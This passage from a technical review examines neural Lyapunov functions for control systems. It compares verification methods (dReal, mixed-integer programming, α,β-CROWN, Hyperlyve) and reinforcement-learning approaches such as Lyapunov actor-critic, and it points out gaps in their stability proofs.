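| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 500 | 430 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Path following | 2 | 500 | 610 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,455 | 50.8 |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 458 |

The times are probably in seconds, though the paper gives no unit. The solver accounts for at most 7 percent of the total time in any task. It took nine times as long on the two-link task as on the ducted fan, which has two more state variables, so its time depends on more than the number of variables. Sicun Gao, one of the three authors, later described scalability as "the key bottleneck" for rigorous neural Lyapunov functions, in Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*.

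*Inverted pendulum.* The sum-of-squares region was an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and the LQR region was a sliver with diameters of 6 and 0.1. The learned region was about three times as large as the LQR region. These sizes reflect the Lyapunov functions more than the controllers. The learned controller's torque, −23.2θ − 6.8θ̇, has no limit, while the torque from gravity never exceeds 0.74. The controller can therefore overcome gravity at any angle, and in this model it brings the pendulum upright from every state.

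The sum-of-squares comparison is also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues write that the polynomial passed the solver's complete check, but that many simulated trajectories escaped from its region. If a Lyapunov function is valid for a controller, trajectories under that controller cannot leave the function's level sets. Either the simulation used a different controller, or the region extended beyond the checked states.

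In the path-following task, a wheeled vehicle has to stay on a circular path of radius 1. The state is the vehicle's distance from the path and its heading error. The learned Lyapunov function is valid for ‖x‖ ≤ 0.8 and gives a larger region of attraction than LQR.

The ducted fan system models a landing aircraft in hover, with two forces as inputs. The learned region was again significantly larger than LQR's.

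In the balancing task, a planar robot made of two linked pendulums, with a motor at each joint, has to stay upright. The Lyapunov function is valid for ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5, and the region of attraction was about three times the size of LQR's. The controller was still linear, and training changed its gains only moderately from their LQR starting values. The first gain, for example, went from −49.5 to −39.5. The appendix also reports a Lyapunov function for a three-link version, with six state variables and the same domain.

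Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than LQR's. The sum-of-squares function passed the solver's check only for the pendulum, so the other tasks have no valid comparison with that method. For the fan and the balancing robot, the researchers relaxed the Lyapunov conditions slightly after training because dReal ran into numerical problems. The solver's proof for those two tasks covers only the relaxed conditions.

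### Known and smooth dynamics

In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the method might not apply to unknown dynamics, such as those of a real robot, or to non-smooth ones, such as those of legged locomotion. The same reviewer asked for learning curves and wanted to know how often training fails, especially on larger systems. Another wanted a test on a physical machine. The objection about unknown dynamics is fundamental because both the risk and the solver use the formula for f, so if the formula is wrong, the solver's proof applies to a different system.

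*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) handles unknown dynamics by learning them first. One network, φ, learns to predict ẋ from samples of the state and input. A second network then learns V and a controller by the counterexample loop, with φ in place of f. For the proof to hold for the real system, the solver has to show a stricter descent condition, ∇V·φ < −β, where the margin β covers the error of φ.

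The error bound comes from three quantities. Let α be the largest error of φ at any sample, and let d be the greatest distance from any state–input pair to its nearest sample. Between samples, the true dynamics can change by at most K_f·d and the network by at most K_φ·d, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. The error is therefore at most

(K_f + K_φ)d + α.

If the norm of V's gradient never exceeds M, this error changes V̇ by at most M times the error's size. If that product is below β, V also decreases along the true system. Training penalizes large gradients of V because a smaller M allows a smaller β.

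In the path-following experiment, K_f was at most 45, K_φ was 108, d was 0.0001 and α was 0.007, so the error was at most 0.0223. With M = 4.43, V̇ could be off by up to 0.099, just under the margin of 0.1.

The states fill a disc of radius 0.8 and the input ranges from −5 to 5, so placing a sample within 0.0001 of every combination of state and input would take at least 4.8 trillion samples. Sampling only the inputs that the final controller chooses would still take at least 64 million. Zhou and colleagues trained on 9 million samples for the Van der Pol oscillator, which had two state variables and no input.

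Like the margin in the grid test, β enlarges the gap at the origin. In the one-dimensional example with u = −0.5x, V̇ is below −0.1 only for |x| above about 0.185, even with a perfect model. To recover convergence, Zhou and colleagues assume that the linear approximation of the true system is known, and that a quadratic Lyapunov function certifies a region of attraction containing the excluded ball. They also assume that a level set of V surrounds the ball and lies inside that region. The learned function then guarantees that a trajectory enters the ball, and the quadratic function guarantees that it converges to the origin. They also prove that if the origin is asymptotically stable, some network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions outside an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of it, but they don't prove that the training loop will find such a network.

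The dynamics are only partly unknown, because the designer needs the linear approximation and K_f. For the path-following task, Zhou and colleagues computed K_f from the equations that were supposed to be unknown to the learner. K_f is a Lipschitz constant, which is easier to estimate than the norm bound that Fiedler and colleagues criticized, but a wrong value would invalidate the proof in the same way. The data also came from simulations without noise.

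On path following and an inverted pendulum, the learned regions were larger than LQR's, and all three learned functions were valid for the true equations. However, the LQR region for path following was conservative. Because the dynamics were treated as unknown, its size came from a rule of thumb that kept angles below 20 degrees.

### Fewer samples and noisy data

Hu and colleagues need far less data because they assume more about the equations. The designer supplies a list of terms Z(x, u) that may occur in the dynamics, and the learner only has to find the matrix A in ẋ = AZ(x, u). Without noise, as many samples as there are terms can be enough to determine A exactly. They used 300 samples for the chaotic Lorenz system and 50 for a magnet that levitates an iron ball. Each system has three state variables, and each list has six terms.

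If the measurements of ẋ contain noise of limited total size, many matrices fit the data, and V has to decrease for all of them. Hu and colleagues derive a sufficient condition,

2V̇ + a‖∇V·Δ‖² + ‖Z₀⁺Z‖²/a < 0,

where V̇ is calculated with the fitted model, Δ is a matrix that bounds the noise and Z₀⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of sampled terms. Training adjusts the positive number a along with the networks. Zhou and colleagues' margin β is the same at every state, but here both added terms shrink with the square of the distance to the origin, provided that all the listed terms vanish there, as they do in both examples. Noise therefore need not widen the gap around the origin.

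The solver still excludes a ball around the origin, which Hu and colleagues cover with a quadratic function based on the linear approximation. They bound the curvature of the dynamics and calculate how far from the origin the linear part dominates. Their formula uses the curvature only inside the ball, but the limit it gives for descent can lie well outside. For the closed loop ẋ = −1.5x + x³ and a ball of radius 0.2, it gives a limit of 2.5, although descent ends at 1.22. Measuring the curvature out to 0.7 gives a limit of 0.71, which is correct and still covers the ball. They also estimate the curvature from sampled states, so this part of the argument is not a formal proof. The Lorenz result has plenty of room for error, with a calculated limit of 0.83 for a ball of radius 0.1. The magnet result has less, with a limit of 0.062 for a radius of 0.04.

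The certified domain for the Lorenz system is also small. It includes only values between −1 and 1 for each variable, while the chaotic motion circles two other equilibria whose first coordinates are about ±8.5.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train V and the controller to withstand any added disturbance up to a limit that varies with the state. The error of a learned model can be treated as such a disturbance if the designer has a bound on it. They tested the method in simulation on six systems.

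This line of work has not answered the reviewer's question about legged robots. Zhou and colleagues' bound assumes that the true dynamics are Lipschitz, and Hu and colleagues' analysis near the origin requires second derivatives. When a foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and neither proof covers such a jump.

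## Proving the Lyapunov conditions for larger networks

Chang and colleagues' pendulum network had six hidden units, and their solver, dReal, slows down sharply on larger ones. Wei and colleagues timed it on another pendulum with two state variables. With one hidden layer of 128 units, dReal proved in 0.06 seconds that V is positive away from the origin. With two such layers it took 55 seconds, and with three it did not finish within an hour. Descent was harder to prove, and two of four runs took more than an hour even with one hidden layer.

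The solver computes a range for each part of a formula separately, without accounting for how the parts depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1. A deep network reuses its inputs many times, which widens the ranges, so the solver has to use smaller boxes. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension, as does the number of states in a grid check.

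Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking positivity and checking descent are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly prove in every case that none exists. The faster methods below exploit the structure of particular networks, but they can still take exponential time in the worst case.

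### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU unit turns its input y into w = max(0, y), which is linear on either side of zero. If y is known to lie between −1 and 2, the following conditions describe the unit exactly:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ 2β, w ≤ y + 1 − β, with β equal to 0 or 1.

A ReLU unit with input y and output w can be written as linear inequalities with a binary variable β. The inequalities force w to be 0 and y to be at most 0 when β = 0, and force w to equal y when β = 1. Writing a whole network this way takes one binary variable per unit, and a mixed-integer solver can then find the largest value of V(x′) − V(x) over a box of states. The solver searches a tree of settings for the binary variables and abandons any branch that cannot beat the best value found so far.

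Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used this encoding for the controller, the Lyapunov function and the dynamics, all leaky ReLU networks. Their largest system was a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables. The dynamics network had 20 hidden units, the controller 24 and the Lyapunov network 36. Since the descent condition evaluates V at both x and x′, the program needs up to 20 + 24 + 2 × 36 = 116 switches for the hidden units alone, which gives about 10³⁵ possible settings. The solver avoids trying most of them, but Dai and colleagues still name scalability as their biggest challenge.

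Dai and colleagues trained their networks with two methods. The first adds the solver's counterexamples to the training data, as in Chang and colleagues' loop. The second adjusts the network weights to reduce the worst violation the solver finds. Fixing the switches reduces the problem to linear equations, which the program uses to calculate how that violation depends on the weights. On small test regions, the first method took 8 seconds for a pendulum and the second took 224. For the 12-state quadrotor, the first method timed out after five days, while the second took 66 hours on average. Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method overfits to its few counterexamples in high dimensions, but they call the comparison inconclusive.

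In simulation, a planar quadrotor with six state variables reached its target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states under the neural network controller and from 8,078 under LQR. LQR often commanded more thrust than the motors could give, whereas the network was trained with the thrust limits.

These proofs apply to a network that approximates the dynamics. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the original equations and bounds them above and below with linear functions. For example, when θ is between 0 and 0.5, sin θ lies between 0.958θ and θ. The solver searches all next states that the bounds allow, so if it finds no violation, there is none under the original equations either. If it finds a violation that does not occur under the original equations, the program splits the box and computes tighter bounds.

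To call the solver as rarely as possible, Wu and colleagues use a gradient search to look for violations during training and run the solver only after a round of this faster search. On a pendulum, the whole procedure took 8 seconds on average, compared with more than 300 when the solver had to find every counterexample. The certified region was about four times as large as LQR's. In a vehicle path-following task, starting from a policy trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO instead of from LQR increased the average region only slightly, from 8 to 9.

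The general solver dReal, used in place of the mixed-integer solver, was good enough for the pendulum, which took 6 seconds. For a cart balancing a pole (four state variables), dReal produced no result in two hours, while the mixed-integer version took about 0.9 hours. For a planar aircraft (six state variables), dReal produced no result in 24 hours, while the mixed-integer version took about 13.

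The certified regions for these two systems were small, filling about 0.13 percent of the cartpole's box and 0.017 percent of the aircraft's. Volume exaggerates the loss in high dimensions, but a box with the same volume as the certified region would still be only about a fifth as wide as the original for the cartpole and a quarter as wide for the aircraft.

Wu and colleagues also corrected an error in choosing the level set in discrete time, where one step can jump past the boundary of the checked region to a point where V is lower. Suppose descent holds for |x| ≤ 1 and V = x² there, but V dips to 0.3 at x = 1.5. A step from 0.9 to 1.5 lowers V from 0.81 to 0.3 but leaves the checked region. Dai and colleagues choose their level set from the lowest value of V on the boundary of the box, which would miss such a dip. Wu and colleagues bound how far one step can go and take the lowest value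 of V over the region between the boundary and that distance.

Like earlier methods, theirs excludes a small region around the origin. They prove that the state reaches this region in finite time and from then on stays in a somewhat larger set, though it may leave the region itself. The larger set shrinks along with the excluded region.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

If the switch β in the ReLU encoding may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities together allow w to be at most

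(2/3)(y + 1).

This is the straight line joining the unit's outputs at y = −1 and y = 2, which are 0 and 2. Bound propagation uses such lines instead of switches. It passes linear upper and lower bounds from layer to layer, which bounds the network's output without any search.

Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between variables that interval arithmetic loses. For w − y, interval arithmetic uses only the ranges 0 ≤ w ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ y ≤ 2, which give bounds of −2 and 3. The line gives w − y ≤ 2/3 − y/3, which is at most 1, and w ≥ y gives w − y ≥ 0, so the linear bounds recover the exact range of 0 to 1.

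The bounds can still be too loose. At y = 0, the line allows an output of 2/3, but the true output is 0. Branch-and-bound splits the problem into parts to tighten them. If the program splits the range of y at 1, the line for the part from −1 to 1 becomes (1/2)(y + 1), which lowers the bound at y = 0 to 1/2. From 1 to 2 the unit is linear, so the bounds are exact. Splitting at 0 instead makes the bounds exact on both parts. The program drops every part where the bounds prove the condition and keeps splitting the others. The standard tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at once.

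Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used it in *Lyapunov-stable neural control for state and output feedback*. They also changed the condition to be proved, requiring descent only inside the level set that they want to certify. In the opening example, x′ = x(0.5 + x²) with V = x², descent fails beyond |x| = 0.707. A method that demands descent on the whole box |x| ≤ 1 would reject this V or retrain it. The new condition requires only that each state in the box satisfy

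V(x) > c or V(x′) < V(x).

With c = 0.49, V passes the descent check, and the level set |x| ≤ 0.7 is a region of attraction. Training no longer has to fix violations in the corners of the box outside the level set. Wei and colleagues also restrict their descent check to a level set.

Yang and colleagues also treat controllers that see only part of the state, such as position but not velocity. Such a controller needs an estimator for the missing variables, and the Lyapunov function has to account for the estimation error as well as the state. This can double the number of variables in the proof. Their verification does not include external disturbances, as Wei and colleagues point out.

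### Training networks that are easy to verify

Training can also use the verifier. For networks without constant terms, Wu and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to compute a lower bound on V over the whole domain, and penalize the network if that bound is negative. Training thus improves the bound as well as V at sampled states.

Wei and colleagues limit how steep the network can be. Each layer of their Lipschitz networks has a fixed maximum slope, from which they derive limits on the second and third derivatives of the whole network. These limits give better bounds on a box. Let Φ be the quantity that must be positive, such as −V̇. In one dimension, for a box with midpoint m and half-width h, a bound K on the slope guarantees

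Φ ≥ Φ(m) − Kh,

while a bound H on the second derivative guarantees

Φ ≥ Φ(m) − |Φ′(m)|h − ½Hh².

The previous section's example, with ẋ = −1.5x + x³ and V = x², has Φ = 3x² − 2x⁴. On the box from 0.8 to 1.2, the true minimum of Φ is 0.17, K is 6.62 and H is 28.6. The slope bound gives only Φ ≥ −0.32, so the program would have to split the box to prove that Φ is positive. The curvature bound gives Φ ≥ 0.03, which proves it for the whole box without splitting.

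The advantage of curvature bounds over slope bounds grows with the number of state variables n. In the worst case, for a smooth Φ and a tolerance δ, the number of boxes grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with slope bounds and like (1/δ)^(n/2) with curvature bounds. For four state variables, making δ 100 times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by 100 million with slope bounds and by 10,000 with curvature bounds.

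On a cartpole, the new method checked the descent condition in 13 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and in 78 seconds for one with three. dReal finished neither check within four hours. The new method took about 8.4 minutes for a planar quadrotor with six state variables and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. On the pendulum, it took less than a second and α,β-CROWN took 4 to 9 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed with numerical or internal errors on the descent condition for every other system, so the two methods' descent times can be compared only on the pendulum.

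Halving the permitted slope of V cut the arm's time to 5.1 hours. Some of that gain may be illusory, because a flatter V also has a smaller V̇, which makes a check with the same tolerance less precise in relative terms. For this reason, Wei and colleagues warn against lowering the slope.

Building positivity into the network, as Pauli and Barreau do, saves little time by comparison. For the arm, the positivity check took 9 seconds out of 9.5 hours.

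Wei and colleagues' proof of invariance may also have a small gap. They set the level c to the lowest value of V at sampled points on the boundary of the domain, but the three conditions they verify do not cover the boundary between those points. If V dips below c there, a trajectory could leave the domain. Because the slope of V is bounded, lowering c slightly would close the gap if the samples are dense enough.

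### Checking one linear piece at a time

A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each. Yarbrough and colleagues list all the pieces and check the Lyapunov conditions on each one separately. Their program, Hyperlyve, starts from one piece and crosses each of its faces to find the neighbours. In a deep network, each layer subdivides the pieces from the layer before. Each piece can be subdivided independently of the others, so many processors can share the work.

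Checking that V is positive then takes only a finite number of evaluations. A linear function on a bounded piece is lowest at a corner, so V is positive if it is positive at every corner other than the origin. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so V̇ there is a fixed weighted sum of the components of f. To check descent, Hyperlyve bounds this sum by branch-and-bound on the original equations. If V̇ is negative on every piece, including its edges, V also falls along trajectories that cross or follow an edge.

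In one dimension, V = |x| has two pieces. For ẋ = −1.5x + x³, the right-hand piece gives V̇ = −1.5x + x³, which is negative for x between 0 and 1.22. This V also works better than x² near the origin, where V̇ is farther from zero. At x = 10⁻⁶, V̇ is about −1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for |x| but only −3 × 10⁻¹² for x², which rounding errors can easily obscure. Hyperlyve leaves a hole of radius 10⁻⁶ around the origin, while the dReal-based tools in the comparison leave holes of about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻².

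Yarbrough and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN and Hyperlyve on the same Lyapunov functions. For a two-joint arm with four state variables and a neural controller, Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN did not finish in an hour. On an almost valid candidate for this arm, Hyperlyve found the one remaining violation in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes. However, the functions came from Hyperlyve's own training loop and suit its method. On easier systems the differences were small, and another tool, Vibecheck, was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system.

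Hyperlyve was also faster than a complete training method by Li and colleagues (2025), which first estimates the region of attraction and then verifies it with α,β-CROWN. For the Lorenz system, Hyperlyve took 43 seconds and the two-stage method took about 425, though the two methods used networks of different types and sizes and certified different sets.

The number of pieces limits the method. For random networks with m units and n state variables, it grows roughly like mⁿ/n!. With 100 units, that is about 5,000 pieces in two dimensions and nearly 30 trillion in ten. Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million pieces of an eight-dimensional network in 16 minutes, but that test did not include checking stability. Hyperlyve also takes the controller as given and trains only the Lyapunov function.

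Hyperlyve's check does not always prove stability throughout the chosen domain, although Yarbrough and colleagues describe it as doing so. One of their test systems is ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, the system without a polynomial Lyapunov function, on the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), x rises at a rate of 90, so the trajectory leaves the square at once, and x reaches about 8,100 before the trajectory returns. As in Chang and colleagues' method, the check certifies only a level set that fits inside the square.

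### How large a system can be certified?

The table lists the main results for systems with at least four state variables. "Hidden units" refers to the Lyapunov network, layer by layer.

| Method | System | State variables | Hidden units | Time | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 10, 10, 4 | 1 day | Level set inside the box, for a learned model |
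| Dai and colleagues | 3D quadrotor | 12 | 16, 12, 8 | 3 days | Size not reported, for a learned model |
| Wu and colleagues | Cartpole | 4 | Not reported | 0.9 hours | 0.13% of the box |
| Wu and colleagues | Planar aircraft | 6 | Not reported | 13 hours | 0.017% of the box |
| Wei and colleagues | Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 14 seconds | 5.4% of the box |
| Wei and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 128 | 8.5 minutes | Size not reported |
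| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | 128 | 9.5 hours | Size not reported |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint arm | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 53 minutes | Descent on the whole box |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic model | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 77 seconds | Descent on the whole box |

These times can't be used to rank the methods, because Wei and colleagues' figures cover only verification, while the others include training, and the experiments ran on different machines. Systems with the same name also differ between papers. Wei and colleagues' certified cartpole region has more than 20 times the volume of Wu and colleagues', but Wei and colleagues' cart is twice as heavy, its motor can exert up to 80 newtons instead of 30, and the system is modeled in continuous time.

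Dai and colleagues' quadrotor has the most state variables, but its proof is for a learned model with 20 hidden units. Among systems whose equations are given, the epidemic model is the largest with a proof. Its variables are the infected shares of ten connected groups. These shares always stay between 0 and 1, so descent on that whole box proves that the infection dies down from any start, apart from the tiny hole. But the model has no controller, and it is an easy case because no network is needed to find a Lyapunov function. Whenever the model's linear approximation is stable, some weighted sum of the infected shares is a Lyapunov function on the box.

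The eight-variable robot arm is the largest system here whose equations are given and whose controller is learned. Its domain keeps the four joint positions within 0.5 to 0.6 of the target, and the proof excludes a ball of radius 0.24. Because the proof allows for a small changing force on the end of the arm, it shows that the arm ends up near the target rather than converging to it. Wei and colleagues expect verification to become intractable as the number of dimensions grows further.

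### What a proof about a model leaves out

In Dai and colleagues' quadrotor simulations, V always fell along trajectories of the learned model, but because of model error it sometimes rose along trajectories of the physical equations. The quadrotor still reached its target. The learned model's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. A low average error would not be enough for a proof anyway, because V can still rise where the error is largest.

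Wei and colleagues allow for disturbances, which can include model error, but they stress that finding a guaranteed bound on that error is a separate problem. Time steps are another source of error. Wu and colleagues' proofs apply to models that update every 0.05 seconds and do not cover how a continuous system moves between updates.

None of these proofs allows for delay between measuring the state and applying the input, and even one step can matter. In the opening example, x′ = 1.5x + x³ + u, suppose the policy u = −x acts on the previous state instead of the present one. Near the origin, the system becomes

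x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k − x_{k−1},

and small deviations oscillate without dying out. Under the LQR policy, u ≈ −1.09x, they grow by about 4 percent per step. The certificate V = x² is still correct for the system without delay. To cover the delay, the designer has to add the previous state to the state vector and prove descent in the larger space, which makes verification harder.

Sensor noise reaches the system through the controller, so a controller with a steep slope amplifies it. Wei and colleagues let the slope of their cartpole controller reach 84, so a measurement error of 0.01 could change the force by up to 0.84 newtons. They suggest filtering the measurements, but a filter adds its own state, which the proof for the unfiltered controller does not include.

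Finally, the solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations. Dai and colleagues stop when the largest violation is around 10⁻⁶. Their condition requires V to fall by at least a fraction ε₂ of its value at each step, so descent is certain only where ε₂V is larger than this tolerance. Wei and colleagues' program can also report success once its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the robot arm, the required rate of descent is only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the target, which is less than the tolerance at distances below 1. If the run ended this way, V might not be falling at some of those states. A larger required rate would remove the doubt, but the network would have to meet a stricter condition.

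## Stability claims learned from sampled data

The proofs so far require equations, either for the system itself or for a model with a known error bound. A model-free learner has only recorded transitions, each containing a state, an input, a cost and the next state. It can use them to check whether a candidate Lyapunov function decreased during each step. It can also train a network so that its output decreases over the recorded steps, but stability also depends on states the learner has never visited.

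### A critic that serves as a Lyapunov function

An actor-critic algorithm trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future cost. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the critic as a candidate Lyapunov function, a method they call Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC). The critic L_c(s, a) is the squared length of a feature vector computed from the state s and action a, so it is never negative. Training fits it to either the discounted value function or the expected sum of costs over the next N steps. Averaging L_c over the policy's actions gives a function of the state alone, L(s).

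A system is "stable in mean cost" if the expected cost goes to zero over time from every starting state whose cost is at most a constant b. In stabilization tasks, the cost c(s) is the expected distance of the next state from the target. The main theorem assumes that the states settle into a unique long-run distribution μ, and that every state with cost at most b can occur as a starting state.

**Theorem.** Suppose there are positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that α₁c(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂c(s) at every state, and

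E_μ[L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −α₃E_μ[c(s)],

where E_μ is the average over states drawn from μ. Then the system is stable in mean cost.

The theorem requires only one inequality about an average, rather than a separate descent condition at each of infinitely many states, but that inequality is equivalent to the theorem's conclusion. If s follows the long-run distribution, so does s′, and L has the same average at both. The left-hand side is therefore zero, and the inequality holds only if the average long-run cost is zero. Any L within the two bounds, even L = c, satisfies the inequality exactly when the system is stable. The theorem therefore gives no easier way to establish stability than measuring the long-run cost directly.

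The assumption of a unique long-run distribution also excludes much of the original problem. In the opening example, x′ = x(0.5 + x²), states within 0.707 of the origin converge to it and states farther out grow without limit, so no single distribution describes the long-run behavior from every starting state.

### The descent term in the policy loss

The actor learns by lowering the average of

λ[L_c(s′, a′) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c]

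over stored data, where a′ is the action that the current policy would take at s′. A second term keeps the policy random enough to explore. The multiplier λ rises while the average in the brackets is positive and falls while it is negative. The loss has no separate term for total cost, so the descent term alone teaches the actor its task.

Han and colleagues take the eventual fall of λ to zero in every training run as evidence that the stability condition holds, but their settings make that doubtful. In four of the seven tasks, L was a sum of costs over a five-step horizon, and α₃ was 1. Suppose the costs from the current step onward are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and L adds up three at a time. After one step L falls from 12 to 9, and adding the current cost of 5 to that change gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2, the fourth cost. With an exact critic and a fixed policy, the bracket in the stability condition (the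 change in L plus the current cost) always equals the first cost beyond the horizon, so its average cannot be negative.

The negative averages must come from something else, such as critic errors or old data. L_c(s, a) evaluates an action that an older policy took, while L_c(s′, a′) evaluates the current policy's choice. If the current policy is better, the bracket can be negative even when the state is not approaching the target.

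### Simulated tasks and disturbance tests

Han and colleagues compared LAC with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a descent term, training each ten times per task. The total costs were similar on four tasks. On the four-legged Minitaur robot, SAC found only mediocre policies, and on two simulated gene networks it sometimes failed. In these networks, three genes repress one another in a ring, and the controller must make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal. From 20 random starting states, every LAC trajectory converged to the reference, while SAC's trajectories diverged or kept oscillating around it.

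For the disturbance tests, they removed the SAC policies that had failed in training and ran 100 trials at each disturbance size:

| Task | Steps | Disturbance | LAC compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 250 | Pushes of 80 to 150 | Fewer falls, also than LQR |
| HalfCheetah: run at 1 m/s | 200 | Joint torques of 0.2 to 2 | Similar for small disturbances, better for large |
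| FetchReach: move a gripper to a goal | 200 | Joint torques of 0.2 to 2 | Similar |
| Swimmer: swim at 1 m/s | 250 | Joint torques of 0.2 to 1 | Better |
| Minitaur: run at 1 m/s | 500 | Input changes of 0.2 to 1 | Better |

The CartPole pushes were 4 to 7.5 times as strong as the controller's maximum force of 20. LAC also worked with pole lengths it had not trained on, while SAC failed at all of them. In the gene network, LAC trained on a sine wave with a period of 200 steps, but it could also follow sine waves with periods of 150 and 400 steps and two constant signals.

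Han and colleagues tested five choices of L on CartPole: horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, and the value function, which has no fixed horizon. All five reached a similar cost, but policies trained with longer horizons fell more often after a push. These experiments are good evidence that the descent term can make policies more robust in simulation, but the theorem does not explain why.

Later methods build on the same theorem. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) adds safety constraints, and *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) extends the result to systems of interacting parts, each with its own actor and critic.

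### From an average to every state

In practice, a learner averages over a finite set of recorded steps, and that average can be negative while part of the state space is unsafe. If L falls by 0.1 at 99 percent of states and rises by 5 at the other 1 percent, the average change is

0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 5 = −0.049.

The same thing happens in the opening example. If we draw states uniformly from |x| ≤ 0.8, the average change in x² over one step is about −0.041. Yet nearly 12 percent of these states have |x| > 0.707, and the system never returns from there.

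Checking the condition at each sample separately is stricter, but it can still miss violations. Suppose 3,000 random states show no violation. If 0.1 percent of all states violated the condition, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The test therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 percent of states violate the condition. This holds only if the function was fixed before the samples were drawn, because training on the same samples might remove violations only at those states.

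A set with 0.1 percent of the volume can also be wide. In a square, it could be a smaller square with 3 percent of the width. In a 12-dimensional box, the state space of a quadrotor, it could be a smaller box with 56 percent of the width. A system also doesn't visit states at random, so if trajectories lead into the violating set, a small share of the volume can account for most of the failures.

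### Almost Lyapunov critics

Some violations of the decrease condition are harmless, because a moving system passes through them before V has risen much. Chang and Gao (2021) use this in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*. They train V with the Lyapunov risk from the earlier counterexample method, but estimate V̇ from two consecutive states as (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt, so they don't need the system's equations. They don't use the task's reward to train V, so the method also works when the reward is for speed and stability is a separate concern.

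The policy learns by a modified version of PPO. Ordinary PPO makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. Chang and Gao replace A with

(1 − β)A + β·min(0, −V̇),

where β sets the weight of stability. With β = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 0.4 scores 0.2 if V falls, but only 0.05 if V rises at a rate of 0.3. A faster fall earns nothing extra. Since V has to match the current policy, each update needs fresh data.

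The stability argument uses a theorem that Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky published in 2020. It concerns the states where V lies between two constants, c₁ and c₂. At most of them, V must fall at a rate of at least aV for some a > 0. The remaining states form a violating set, where V may fall more slowly or even rise, though always at a rate below ac₁. If each connected piece of this set has a volume of at most ε, and ε is small enough, then every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ − r eventually stays where V ≤ c₁ + r. The margin is

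r = hε^(1/n) + gε,

where n is the number of state variables, and h and g are constants that depend on the system and V.

The theorem rules out false equilibria inside the region, where they would trap the system. V̇ is zero at an equilibrium and changes gradually around it, so every false equilibrium lies in a violating piece of at least some minimum size. A small enough ε excludes pieces that large.

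Chang and Gao find the violating set by dividing the state space into cells and estimating V̇ at the centre of each. The cell size has to depend on how quickly V̇ can vary, which a learner without equations does not know. They also report no values for h, g or the largest permitted ε, so the plots suggest but do not prove that the conditions hold. Even with ten cells per axis, a quadrotor's 12 state variables would require 10¹² cells. The margin r also shrinks slowly with ε in high dimensions. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the factor ε^(1/n) is 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.32 in twelve.

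On an inverted pendulum, the learned V had only a few scattered violations, near the centre of the chosen level set. The quadratic function from LQR failed the test for the same controller, and a V fitted to an ordinary PPO policy had many more violations. Chang and Gao's method and LAC both brought the pendulum upright directly, whereas PPO and SAC sometimes let it swing down first.

The differences were larger on other tasks. Chang and Gao's method learned to fly the simulated quadrotor along a horizontal path, but LAC did not. All methods could steer a car along the training path, but on a new path Chang and Gao's controller tracked well. Chang and Gao attribute this to its region of attraction. On two walking robots, their method learned about as fast as SAC and kept a steadier posture.

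*MSACL* (2025), an actor-critic method, uses data from several consecutive steps and aims for exponential stability, where the distance to the target shrinks at a guaranteed rate. Its baselines include LAC and Chang and Gao's method. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) extends the idea to continuous time and applies it to a cart-pole.

### L-REINFORCE and the finite-sample guarantee

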